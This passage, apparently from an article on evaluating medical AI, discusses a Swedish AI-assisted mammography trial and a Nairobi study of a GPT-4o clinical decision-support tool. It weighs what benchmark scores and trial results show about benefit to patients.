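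Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so finding more isn't always a benefit. A better sign of benefit is the number of interval cancers, which appear between screenings and include some that the earlier screening missed. Gommers and colleagues reported in 2026 that there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group screened as usual. Chance could explain that difference, but the trial met its aim of showing that the AI group did no worse.

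A radiologist who screens mammograms looks at images and decides whether to call the woman back, usually without meeting her. The 2019 test asked for nearly the same thing, so applying its results to the job took little extrapolation. A written case resembles a consultation much less closely. The trial kept at least one radiologist on every mammogram, so it supports using the system to assist radiologists but doesn't show what would happen if it worked alone.

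Some evidence on language models also comes from practice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had a GPT-4o tool that warned them about possible mistakes. Physicians who later reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Those clinicians' patients did not report a significantly better recovery. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, was a partner in the study.

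GPT-4o scored below attending physicians on the script concordance test, yet it seems to have helped the Nairobi clinicians. A tool can catch a forgotten question or a wrong dose without outscoring its user. The Nairobi result is weak evidence that higher test scores lead to better care, since a model with lower scores might have caught most of the same mistakes. The Swedish trial also used a single system. Randomly assigning clinics to two models with very different exam scores, in otherwise identical tools, would show whether the higher score made any difference to patients.
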